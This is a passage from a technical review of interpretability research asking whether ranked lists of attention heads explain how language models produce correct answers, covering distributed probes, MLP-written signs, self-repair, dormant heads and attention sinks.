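Probe searches and effect-based searches rank heads differently, but both rest on the assumption that a ranked list of heads is useful. Some evidence counts against this. A model may spread information about an answer over hundreds of heads, produce the answer through interactions among them, or write it mainly with its MLP layers. In any of these cases, the top-ranked heads may contribute to the answer without explaining it.

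### Correctness spread over many heads

The most direct evidence of spread comes from *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, a study of multiple-choice questions. Its researchers recorded the outputs of all 960 heads in DeepSeek-7B-Chat at the last token of each answer option. For every head they trained a probe, in this case a small neural network, to predict the "residual correctness" of option $j$:

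$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives option $j$. If the model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 30%, their values of $r$ are 0.4 and −0.3. A probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in $r$ that it predicts on questions it wasn't trained on.

The best head had an R² of 0.085, and the average was 0.022. It took the top 526 heads to reach 80% of the summed scores. The top 48, the number that Inference-Time Intervention steered in LLaMA-7B, accounted for 15.8%. If every head had the same score, 48 heads would account for 5% and it would take 768 to reach 80%, so the scores are uneven but far from concentrated.

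This sum is only a rough measure of spread because R² values from separate heads can't simply be added. Two heads with identical outputs and an R² of 0.05 each count as 0.10 in the sum, but a probe on both would still reach only 0.05. The sum can also miss information. If one head's output is a signal plus noise and another's is the same noise alone, the second predicts nothing by itself, yet subtracting it from the first recovers the signal. In DeepSeek, an average of 0.022 over 960 heads gives a total of about 21. No probe can have an R² above 1, so much of that total must be the same information counted repeatedly. The figure of 526 is therefore not the number of heads a probe needs to recover most of the signal, which one would find by adding heads to a joint probe until its accuracy on new questions stopped rising.

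The choice of target is a bigger problem if the goal is to find the answer itself. Residual correctness leaves out what the model already expresses in its probabilities. If a head supplies the answer and the model uses it fully, that head's output won't help predict the remaining error, and its R² will be near zero. The analysis therefore measures information the model failed to use. This may be one reason the result looks so different from that of Li and colleagues, whose best single head did almost as well as all the heads together.

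CORAL also looked for smaller units in the residual stream, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Removing 300 features one at a time changed calibration error (the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) by an average of about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with the 128 most beneficial features slightly lowered accuracy. A probe on the whole stream was far more useful, raising DeepSeek's accuracy on RACE, a reading test, from 55.7% to 73.1%. However, this method adds the probe's predictions to the model's output probabilities and does not change the activations. The gain shows that correctness can be decoded from the stream as a whole, but not that the model uses it in that spread-out form.

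### Facts assembled from partial contributions

Spread can also mean that each head supplies a different part of an answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They used direct logit attribution, split by the position that each head reads from, and found several kinds of contribution:

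- Subject heads read mainly from "The Colosseum" and raise things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read mainly from "is in the country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both places and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLP layers also raise many answers of the type that the relation calls for.

Subject heads contribute information about the subject even when it is irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one of them raises the score for "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Most of these contributions could not produce the right answer alone, but they overlap in raising its score, so it gets the highest total.

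An invented example with two heads shows how this affects a search. Each number is the amount one head adds to one city's logit after the prompt "The capital of Australia is".

| | Canberra | Sydney | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither head alone scores "Canberra" above both "Sydney" and "Rome", but the sum of their outputs does. The choice of wrong answer determines which part of the fact a search can find. Pairing "Canberra" with "Sydney" selects only the relation head, and pairing it with "Rome" selects only the subject head. Both heads contribute to the answer, but the relation head would raise "Canberra" just as much in a question about France.

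Real relation heads come close to this description. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the most important ones, average performance did not fall, which suggests these heads' outputs barely depend on the subject. They caution that this seems less true of larger models. Splitting a head's contribution by position can also mislead, because earlier layers may already have moved information about the subject to the words that follow it.

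### Signs written by MLP layers

In some cases the components that write an answer are not heads. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied single-token mistakes in which a model writes a plus sign where a calculation needs a minus, or the reverse. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote one wrong sign partway through calculating a determinant, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and gave 323 instead of 83.

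The study tested five open models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, and collected 3,253 solutions, some with a sign error and some correct. It used 1,000 of these to choose the layers to study and the other 2,253 to test predictions fixed in advance. For each one, it replayed the model's own solution up to the sign and measured the "sign lead", the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign.

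The logit lens shows where the lead arises by converting the residual stream after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. Direct logit attribution traced most of the lead to a few late MLP layers, which also wrote the sign in correct solutions. Their behaviour varied between models. Two layers in Qwen pushed toward minus regardless of which sign the model was writing, while a layer near the end of Llama-3.3-70B strengthened whichever sign was already ahead.

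Agarwal and colleagues then removed components and measured the change in the lead. They ablated head outputs at the position where the model chooses the sign, using zero ablation in Gemma, Mistral and Phi and mean ablation in Llama and Qwen. For MLP layers, they removed only the part of the output that favours one sign over the other. The table shows the results, in logits, for determinants with a wrong sign. The last column comes from a separate steering experiment and gives the share of written minus signs that changed to plus. Most of these minus signs were wrong, but a few were locally right, and changing those to plus was the opposite of the intended repair.

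| Model | Strongest single head | Strongest single MLP layer | Chosen MLP layers together | Minus signs changed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | 34% |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | 28% |

In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, removing the chosen MLP layers together had a much larger effect than removing any one head or layer. Setting all the heads in one late layer of Qwen to zero did not correct any signs. The figure for Phi's heads comes from the data used to choose components, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

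These results are good evidence that late MLP layers write the sign in some models, but weaker evidence that heads play no part in choosing it. The researchers tested between 5 and 12 heads in each model, out of more than a thousand, and picked them from late layers by their direct attribution. A head in a middle layer could bring the relevant information to the position of the sign, and later MLP layers could then convert it into a preference for plus or minus. The search would miss that head. (COMPASS did improve mathematical answers by steering late heads, but apparently by changing how the replies began.)

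Gemma has heads that work in this indirect way. According to the paper, no single head changed the lead by more than 0.46 logits, but its appendix lists larger effects for integration by parts. In the data used to choose components, removing one head lowered the lead by 1.01 and removing another raised it by 1.36. Both heads had almost no direct attribution, so they must have acted through later components. The effects shrank to −0.45 and +0.51 on the held-out cases. In Phi, by contrast, one head had a higher direct attribution than any MLP layer, but removing it changed almost nothing.

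The steering experiment subtracted a "minus" direction from the outputs of two late layers in each model. This direction is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two signs, adjusted for the final normalisation. In four of the models, steering at the strongest setting changed 28% to 81% of the wrongly solved cases with a minus sign, depending on the task. In Phi, it changed 3% for determinants and 4% for integration by parts, even though nearly all of Phi's errors peaked late in the network.

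According to Agarwal and colleagues, Phi resists because about 15 late layers contribute to the sign and the median lead is 17.8 logits, so a push that would reverse the sign in another model is too small. They conclude that knowing where a model writes something does not guarantee that one can change it there. But it is doubtful that they had found the right layers in Phi. On determinants in the held-out data, removing the chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.19, while removing random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. Phi's resistance may therefore reflect the limits of attribution as much as the limits of steering.

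In Llama, the edit also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants into plus signs and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, so the direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong". Comparing correct and incorrect solutions would therefore not isolate a faulty component, because the same layers produce both.

### Heads that respond to other heads

Even where heads do most of the computation, removing them one at a time can misrepresent what each contributes, because later heads respond to earlier ones. The rest of the network can compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair.

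The best-understood example involves head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, or L10H7. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this head mostly prevents the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

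To test how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers restricted the head to do almost nothing else. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. They also found from the head's weights that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most.

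Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head has less to suppress when the copying stops. Suppose a text says John and Mary went to a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". Three heads copy "John" to the end. L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, partly suppress it. If a researcher removes the three copying heads, the two negative heads suppress "John" less. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components. Some of the rest came from backup heads, which begin copying the name.

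A small example shows how this misleads a search. Suppose head A adds 3 logits to the lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney", and head B, in a later layer, removes two thirds of whatever A adds. The rest of the model gives "Canberra" a lead of 1 logit.

| Heads removed | A's contribution | B's contribution | Final lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2 | 2 | |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
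| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Removing A lowers the lead by only 1, although A adds 3 in a normal run. A ranking by the size of the change would put B first, and a search for heads whose removal lowers the lead would leave B out. The separate effects add up to a rise of 1, but removing both heads lowers the lead by 1. Direct logit attribution gives the right contributions for the normal run, 3 and −2, but it does not show that B's contribution depends on A's. Finding that dependence requires removing A and measuring B again.

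B also isn't necessarily a defect just because the answer improves without it. Copy suppression reduces GPT-2 Small's average prediction error, so a head that lowers the right answer's score on one set of questions may be useful on most other text.

### Writers and cancellers

Opposing heads can also mask each other's effects when a researcher removes them as a group. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the examples in a prompt. These heads are named after function vectors, which are combinations of head outputs that can make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without any examples.

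Wang gave three small Pythia models four pairs of numbers with labels, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", and asked for the label of a fifth pair. The labels followed a hidden rule, for example that the label is A when the numbers add up to more than 7. Wang used direct attribution and then patching to divide the relevant heads into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.

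In Pythia-410M, on a family of rules about thresholds and equality, removing the 8 writers lowered this difference by 0.25 and removing the 6 cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all 14 heads together left it unchanged, so someone who tested only the whole group would conclude that the heads had no role in the task. The balance was less exact with mean ablation, where removing all 14 lowered the difference by 0.17. In the other five combinations of model and rule family, the writers outweighed the cancellers.

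Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the models were not good at these tasks to begin with, choosing the correct one of two labels in 55% to 61% of cases. A more capable model might have a different balance of heads.

Unlike heads A and B in the example above, the writers and cancellers had nearly additive effects. Their joint effect differed from the sum of the separate ones by at most 0.09. Testing the groups separately and keeping track of the sign therefore described their effects well. Wang's ranking of heads by the size of their ablation effect, which ignored the sign, did not, because it found mostly opposite kinds of heads in two similar tasks. Across the three models, the top 20 lists contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers for the threshold rules, and 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13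 cancellers for the divisibility rules.

A head's role can also change with the task. Removing the cancellers for the threshold rules lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56 on prompts that asked for antonyms, so the group helped there. On prompts that asked for a country's capital, removing the same group raised the correct answer's logit. A list of "correctness heads" from one task may therefore include heads that lower the correct answer's logit in another.

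### Units smaller than a head

All these methods treat a head as one unit, but a single head may do several unrelated things, and several heads may share one function. This is called attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Some of these heads also copy words and complete acronyms. A probe trained on the output of such a head mixes these functions. When several heads share a function, each may have too weak an effect for a search to select it.

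Their solution is to train a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of small units. A unit has attention weights like an ordinary head, but it reads a single number from each earlier position and writes along a single direction $w$. Its output at position $i$ is:

$$z_i\, w, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the number the unit reads at position $j$. Only the units with the largest $z_i$ contribute to the output. The replacement learns to reproduce the original layer's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in a layer, and 128 units are active at each token.

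Some of these units are much easier to describe than heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the end. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the units identify the number only in combination. Using smaller units therefore doesn't necessarily put the whole answer in one place.

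The paper gives two estimates of how often heads share a function. According to the main text, about 25% of the units in Pythia-160M are spread across several heads, while the appendix gives a figure of about half. The appendix counts how many heads are needed to account for 90% of a unit's output. One head was enough for about half of the units, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Both estimates depend on which units the training produced, so they are not a direct count of the functions in the original model.

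The decomposition has other limits. Units in the same group share the weights that determine where they attend, so they are not fully independent. Most units are never active, and the replacement does not reproduce the layer exactly. A function spread over several layers still appears as separate units.

The paired search for correct answers would work on these units with little change. Each unit already has a direction, so one could compare $z$ for "Canberra" and "Sydney" without training a probe. But Llama-3.1-8B would have about a million units to test instead of 1,024 heads. With 200 held-out pairs, the Bonferroni threshold would rise from about 64% to about 69%, and a unit active on only a few questions might never reach it.

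Researchers have also tried to divide heads into smaller parts. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) does this by using a standard matrix method to break down a head's attention to a pair of tokens. In the Pythia heads it examined, attention generally depended on fewer of these parts as training went on, which suggests that the parts correspond to something the model learned. This approach can separate several functions within one head, but it does not group heads that share a function.

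Other work builds circuits from transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a leading version of this method keeps the attention patterns fixed from the original run. Such a circuit could show that information moved from "Australia" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Australia". The method also adds error terms for whatever the transcoders miss, which guarantees that it reproduces the model's output on the original prompt, so that match isn't evidence that the circuit is complete.

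### Functions that concentrate in a few heads

The main counterargument is that some functions do concentrate in identifiable heads. The standard example is induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Harry" and raises that token's logit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes induction heads as a mechanism found in many modern language models.

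He et al. measured how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M contributes to induction. One head in layer 5 scored 4.00, and the next highest scored 0.89. Most heads scored close to zero, but three scored about −1, which means they worked against induction. A ranked list of heads therefore describes this function fairly accurately. L10H7 also supports using single heads as the unit, because one mechanism explains most of what it does across ordinary text.

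Even induction can be split across heads. One of the smaller units that He and colleagues found handles induction for the word "you", and two heads contribute almost equally to it. Induction and copy suppression are also simple operations that apply to nearly any text, whereas recalling that Canberra is the capital of Australia requires a specific fact and a way to select it. Work by Chughtai and colleagues suggests that models combine several components to recall such facts.

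A model can answer multiple-choice questions using a consistent set of heads whose function remains unclear. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. In three Llama models that answered well in both formats, nearly the same heads accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer in each format, and the most important heads ranked in the same order.

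When the options come first, the model cannot mark one of them as correct while processing it, because the question comes later. The author takes the similarity of the heads across the two formats as a sign that the model uses another mechanism in both. But as the author acknowledges, the list of heads would look the same if those heads took part in a different mechanism in each format.

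## How inactive heads affect the search

A search can find only the heads that do something on the inputs it uses. On any one input, many heads add very little to the residual stream. A head is inactive, or dormant, on an input if removing it barely changes the model's performance on that input. A comparison of correct and incorrect answers can miss such a head even if another task depends on it. It can also rank the head near the top, because a probe may detect a difference far too small to affect the answer.

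### How a head becomes inactive

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing when no earlier token is relevant. In trained models, it can instead attend to an attention sink, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. The sink is usually the first token, and its value vector is often close to zero. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so when a head attends almost entirely to a sink with a near-zero value vector, its output is also close to zero.

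Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.97, and that token's value vector has length 0.1. The other tokens share the remaining 0.03 and have value vectors of length 5. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 5, or about 0.25. If the head attended only to one of the other tokens, the length would be 5.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove the reverse: if a head attends strongly to one token and still has a small output, that token's value vector must be small. For a head that gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ and has an output no longer than $\delta$,

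$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With the numbers above, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.41.

Softmax seems to be why models need sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model must do nothing until a trigger token appears. Any single-layer softmax model that makes almost no errors on this task must put nearly all its attention on the sink at every non-trigger position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, can solve the same task without a sink. The proof covers only single-layer models and this one kind of task.

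### Heads that are active on some texts and dormant on others

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) explain sinks as the result of heads switching on or off depending on the input. They trained small transformers on artificial text in which each token usually depends only on the one before it. After any of three trigger tokens, the next token is instead a copy of the one before the trigger. In a model with one head and one MLP layer, the MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned to copy. The head attended to the token it had to copy at trigger tokens, and to the start token, which had the smallest value vector, at all others. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

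According to Guo and colleagues, the two features of a sink, heavy attention and a small value vector, reinforce each other during training. When a head has nothing useful to add, its attention moves toward tokens with small value vectors because they add the least to its output. Heavy attention to a token then pushes that token's value vector closer to zero.

Guo and colleagues also found a clear case in a full language model, Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 is dormant on Wikipedia text, where it attends to the first token, and active on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model considerably worse at predicting code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. (The paper counts from zero, so this is the 26th head in the 17th layer. The head is labeled 26 in one sentence, but 25 in both the figure and the description of the experiment.) They chose this head because the condition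 that activates it is easy to describe, and they note that other heads may have subtler conditions.

A head with a strong sink can still be active. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so the heads that attended to them added almost nothing. Others had value vectors of ordinary length, and the heads that attended to them added nearly the same vector at every position, which they call broadcasting. The attention patterns looked alike, so distinguishing the two kinds required examining the value vectors and outputs.

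A head that broadcasts from the first token copies that token's value vector to later positions. In a language model, the first token attends only to itself, so this vector is the same whatever text follows. If the head gives it the same weight after "Canberra" and after "Sydney", subtracting one output from the other removes the broadcast. Zero ablation removes it from the running model, where later layers may depend on it, so such a head could score 50% on the pairs and still have a large ablation effect.

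### Measuring inactivity

The most extensive test of ways to identify inactive heads is *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares 12 scores in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Six of the scores measure a head directly, and the other six are the same measurements divided by the average for the heads in the same layer.

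| Quantity measured | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low, because a few tokens get most of the attention |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Small |
| Average length of all value vectors | Small |
| Length of the head output at the last token | Small |
| Average length of the head output over all tokens | Small |

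To test a score, they set the outputs of the heads it identified to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU. They selected the heads separately for each forward pass, so a head could be removed for one question and kept for the next. They tried seven thresholds per score, chosen to remove at most about 30% of heads. As a baseline, they removed heads uniformly at random.

The baseline matters because a model might tolerate the loss of any small set of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Bair and colleagues found that removing five random heads out of 1,024 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 points. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 17.1% of the same model's heads, chosen by the best score, and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of normal. The two tests are not directly comparable, because GSM8K requires a written solution and MMLU only a choice between options.

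On average across the 14 models, 12.2% of heads could be removed within the same limit. Attention to the first token, the measure used in earlier work, identified only 4.6%. The 12.2% is somewhat inflated because the best of the other 11 scores was chosen separately for each model, using the same test results. The gap is still large when one score is fixed in advance. In three models for which the paper gives figures, the average output length relative to the layer identified 8.6% of heads, compared with 2.6% for attention to the first token. Measuring the output after the output projection gave 8.3%, so where it was measured made little difference.

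Relative output length was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the best three in 13. It works better than attention weight because it measures the result of the whole calculation. A head may split its attention between two sinks, or use the second token as its sink, as heads in Qwen2.5-7B tend to do. It may also spread its attention over many tokens with small value vectors. Such heads have small outputs but don't necessarily give the first token a high weight. The differences were largest in the three fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, output length identified 19.5% of heads as inactive, while first-token attention identified 1.5%.

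Attention weight also needed a different threshold for each dataset. To select 15% of the heads in that model, the average weight on the first token had to exceed 0.08 on MMLU but 0.27 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. For output length, the thresholds were similar, at 46% and 44% of the layer average.

Under these thresholds, a head can count as "inactive" and still have a sizeable output. Many of the heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed had outputs of up to almost half the average length for their layer, and a probe could easily read information from such an output. Individual answers could also have changed while accuracy stayed within 1%. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so a fall of one percentage point is about 140 questions, and more answers could have changed if some improved while others got worse.

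High attention to the first token is still useful evidence that a head is inactive. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing heads with very high first-token attention (strong sink heads) barely changed MMLU accuracy, especially in the deeper layers. These results are consistent with those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues if most strong sink heads are inactive but many other heads are inactive too.

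However, a high sink score doesn't always mean a head is dispensable. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that in models that process several media, such as video and sound, removing some heads with high sink scores improved performance, while removing others with similar scores made it worse. Heads that are dispensable one at a time may also matter together. When Sok and colleagues permanently removed the strongest sink heads from Llama-3.1-8B at a pruning ratio of 25%, average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

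Newer architectures make attention to the first token even less reliable as a sign that a head is inactive. Some models have a learned sink parameter that absorbs attention without corresponding to any token, and others have a gate that turns a head down. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that one model can use more than one of these mechanisms, and suggests looking for high attention weights combined with small value vectors. The length of a head's output vector identifies inactive heads in all these cases, if researchers measure it after any gate.

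### High scores from tiny outputs

If a head's output were exactly zero for both responses, the difference $a^+ - a^-$ would be zero and a probe would have nothing to learn from. But real outputs are rarely zero, and the paired score depends only on the sign of $w \cdot (a^+ - a^-)$, so dividing all of a head's outputs by 100 doesn't change the score.

Suppose the average output length in a layer is 10. Head A's outputs have a length of about 0.1, or 1% of the average, and head B's have a length of about 10. The table gives the difference between the correct and incorrect responses along each head's correctness direction, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

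| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average difference | 0.02 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.01 | 2 |
| Pairs in the right order | 98% | 69% |

A probe search would rank head A first by a wide margin. But if each unit along the correctness direction adds one logit to the correct answer's lead, head A adds 0.02 on average and head B adds 1. This multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 1.02 for head A and 2.7 for head B. Head A might still matter if its output projection or a later layer amplified the difference, so the search also needs to test its effect.

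Researchers often standardise each number in the head output to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which hides the problem further by putting heads A and B on the same scale. Leaving the data unscaled and penalising large probe weights does not solve the problem. For a head with tiny outputs, a strong penalty shrinks the weights of a logistic regression on paired differences until they point along the average difference. The paired score depends only on the direction of the weights, so their small size does not affect it.

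The size of a head's output also affects steering, because Inference-Time Intervention scales its edit to the standard deviation of the head's outputs. If head A's standard deviation were 0.01, an edit of 15 standard deviations would shift its output by only 0.15, in a layer where the average output length is 10. Head A would take one of the 48 places and have almost no effect. Steering could therefore fail because the selected heads were nearly inactive, even if their correctness directions were accurate.

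### Heads that are active for only one response

A head can also separate a pair because it is active for one response and inactive for the other. Its output is then large in one run and close to zero in the other, so the difference between them is roughly the output from the active run. A probe can order such pairs correctly without any information about which answer is true.

In TruthfulQA, 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones open with a negation. Suppose a head is active only after such an opening. If negations in the two answers to a question are independent, the head is active for only the true answer in 23.5% of pairs and for only the false answer in 4.5%. If the remaining 72% are ordered at random, the head scores about 60%. With 2,000 pairs, that score would be easy to distinguish from chance, even though the head responds only to a negating word.

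Several detectors of wrong answers use only attention patterns. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) measured how much attention each token receives from later tokens. They kept the few highest values for each head and trained a logistic regression on them, without using head outputs, to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Across four models and seven datasets, the AUROC ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90, and the method beat the other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 cases.

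This shows that the concentration of attention can predict correctness, but the study compared answers to different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the relationship. The detector also relied more on sinks with large value vectors, which do contribute to the output, so it measured more than whether heads were inactive. Binkowski and colleagues describe the signal as correlational.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports that a probe could predict correctness from how far each head's attention was from uniform, but removing individual heads selected by the probe had little effect on performance.

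A simple control is to rank the two responses only by the length of the head's output vector, ignoring its direction. The researcher uses the training pairs to decide whether the longer or the shorter vector indicates the correct answer, then tests this rule on held-out pairs. If it does as well as the full probe, the head's level of activity is enough to explain the result. The difference in activity may still be meaningful, because a head could become active in response to an error. Counterbalanced questions can help show whether the head is reacting to errors or to particular words.

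The correct and incorrect responses also need to match in length. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tracked three texts as they grew longer and found that fewer heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct met the first-token criterion. A longer text gives each head more tokens to attend to. If wrong answers are usually longer, some heads could distinguish them from correct ones merely because heads are less likely to concentrate their attention on the first token in longer text.

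### Heads that matter on other inputs

The search can also miss a head that is active on only a few of the sampled questions. Suppose a head is active on only 10 of 200 held-out pairs and orders all 10 correctly. If it orders the other 190 at random, its expected score is (10 + 95) / 200, or 52.5%, below the 64% needed after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads.

Scoring only the pairs on which a head is active would help, as long as the researcher selects them without using the labels, for example by keeping every pair in which the head's output on either response exceeds a fixed length. Ten active pairs would still be too few, because a head needs at least 15 to pass the same correction, even if it gets every pair right. The questions therefore have to include enough cases that activate the head.

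Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) describe a related distinction between context-sensitive and context-insensitive heads in their paper on Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*), a method that narrows down the heads before running a slower causal search. Induction heads are context-sensitive because they show their characteristic attention pattern only when the text contains a repeated sequence. A head that always attends to the previous token is context-insensitive, but a task may still depend on it.

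Andersen and colleagues first ranked heads by the size of their weights and activations, which tended to discard context-sensitive heads. They then ranked heads by the difference between their activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt, such as "John and Mary went to the store, John bought a drink for" and the same sentence with "Alex" as the buyer. This kept more of the context-sensitive heads on some tasks but missed heads that behave the same way on both prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the causal search found 21 heads for this task. The first ranking kept 17 of them, the second kept 16, and merging the two kept 19.

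The second ranking uses the same subtraction as a nearest-neighbour comparison, so both miss heads that contribute equally to correct and incorrect answers. For example, a head that passes on the fact that the question asks for a capital, and does so equally for "Canberra" and "Sydney", scores 50% even if the model cannot answer without it. Changing the question instead of the answer could reveal this head. However, a head with a constant attention pattern can still have different outputs. A previous-token head measured at the full stop after the answer will carry different vectors for "Canberra" and "Sydney" because it attends to different words.

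The instruction can change which heads are involved, even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 1B the same adjectives with an instruction to state either the comparative or the antonym. They traced paths from the end of the instruction to the output, following the tokens that each head attended to most, and kept those that ranked the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. They counted a head as active if it was part of such a path, a different criterion from output length.

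The active heads were nearly the same for both instructions in the first two layers but differed in later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early layers build a representation of the instruction, which then determines which later heads are active. Their comparison between instructions is mostly visual, because the similarity values they report compare settings of the tracing method. If the conclusion holds, heads found by asking the model "Is this answer correct?" may differ from those that matter when it answers the question itself.

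The patching experiments also suggest that testing one component at a time can understate its importance. Restoring the instruction's representation in two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone. A component may therefore seem unimportant only because a component it depends on is inactive in the test.

### Reporting output length, probe score and ablation effect together

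No single measurement separates all these cases, so a search should report three for every head: the length of its output, its paired probe score and the effect of removing it. Only the third needs extra passes through the model, since the first two come from the same runs.

1. Record each head's output length for both responses, at the position where the probe measures it and averaged over the text. Divide by the average for the layer. These two lengths can disagree. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each to pick about 10% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that both picked made up 58% of all those that either picked.
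2. Calculate the paired score on held-out pairs, and next to it the score from output length alone.
3. Set the head's output to zero in each run and measure the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over the incorrect one. Logits or log-probabilities are better than accuracy here, because a small change may not flip any answers.
4. Repeat the measurements with another set of questions and another instruction.

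Zero ablation is the right test for inactivity, though mean ablation is often preferable elsewhere. If a head is dormant on most questions about capitals but active on code, its average output over both kinds of text is far from zero. Mean ablation on a question about capitals would then add a vector that the head would not have produced there. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that setting an inactive sink's value vector to zero changed little, whereas replacing it with an ordinary value vector disturbed the final representations. Patching in an output from a run where the head was active can likewise open a dormant pathway.

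The combination of results suggests what to conclude about a head:

| Output length | Paired score | Effect of removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small for both responses | Near 50% | Little or none | The head is inactive on these questions |
| Small for both responses | High | Little or none | The difference is decodable but too small to matter here |
| Large for one response only | High | Mostly on that response | The head's activity separates the pair, so its trigger needs checking |
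| Large for both responses | High | Little or none | The model does not use the information, or backup heads replace it |
| Large for both responses | Near 50% | Large | The head supplies something that both answers need |
| Large for both responses | High | Large | The head is a good candidate for further tests |

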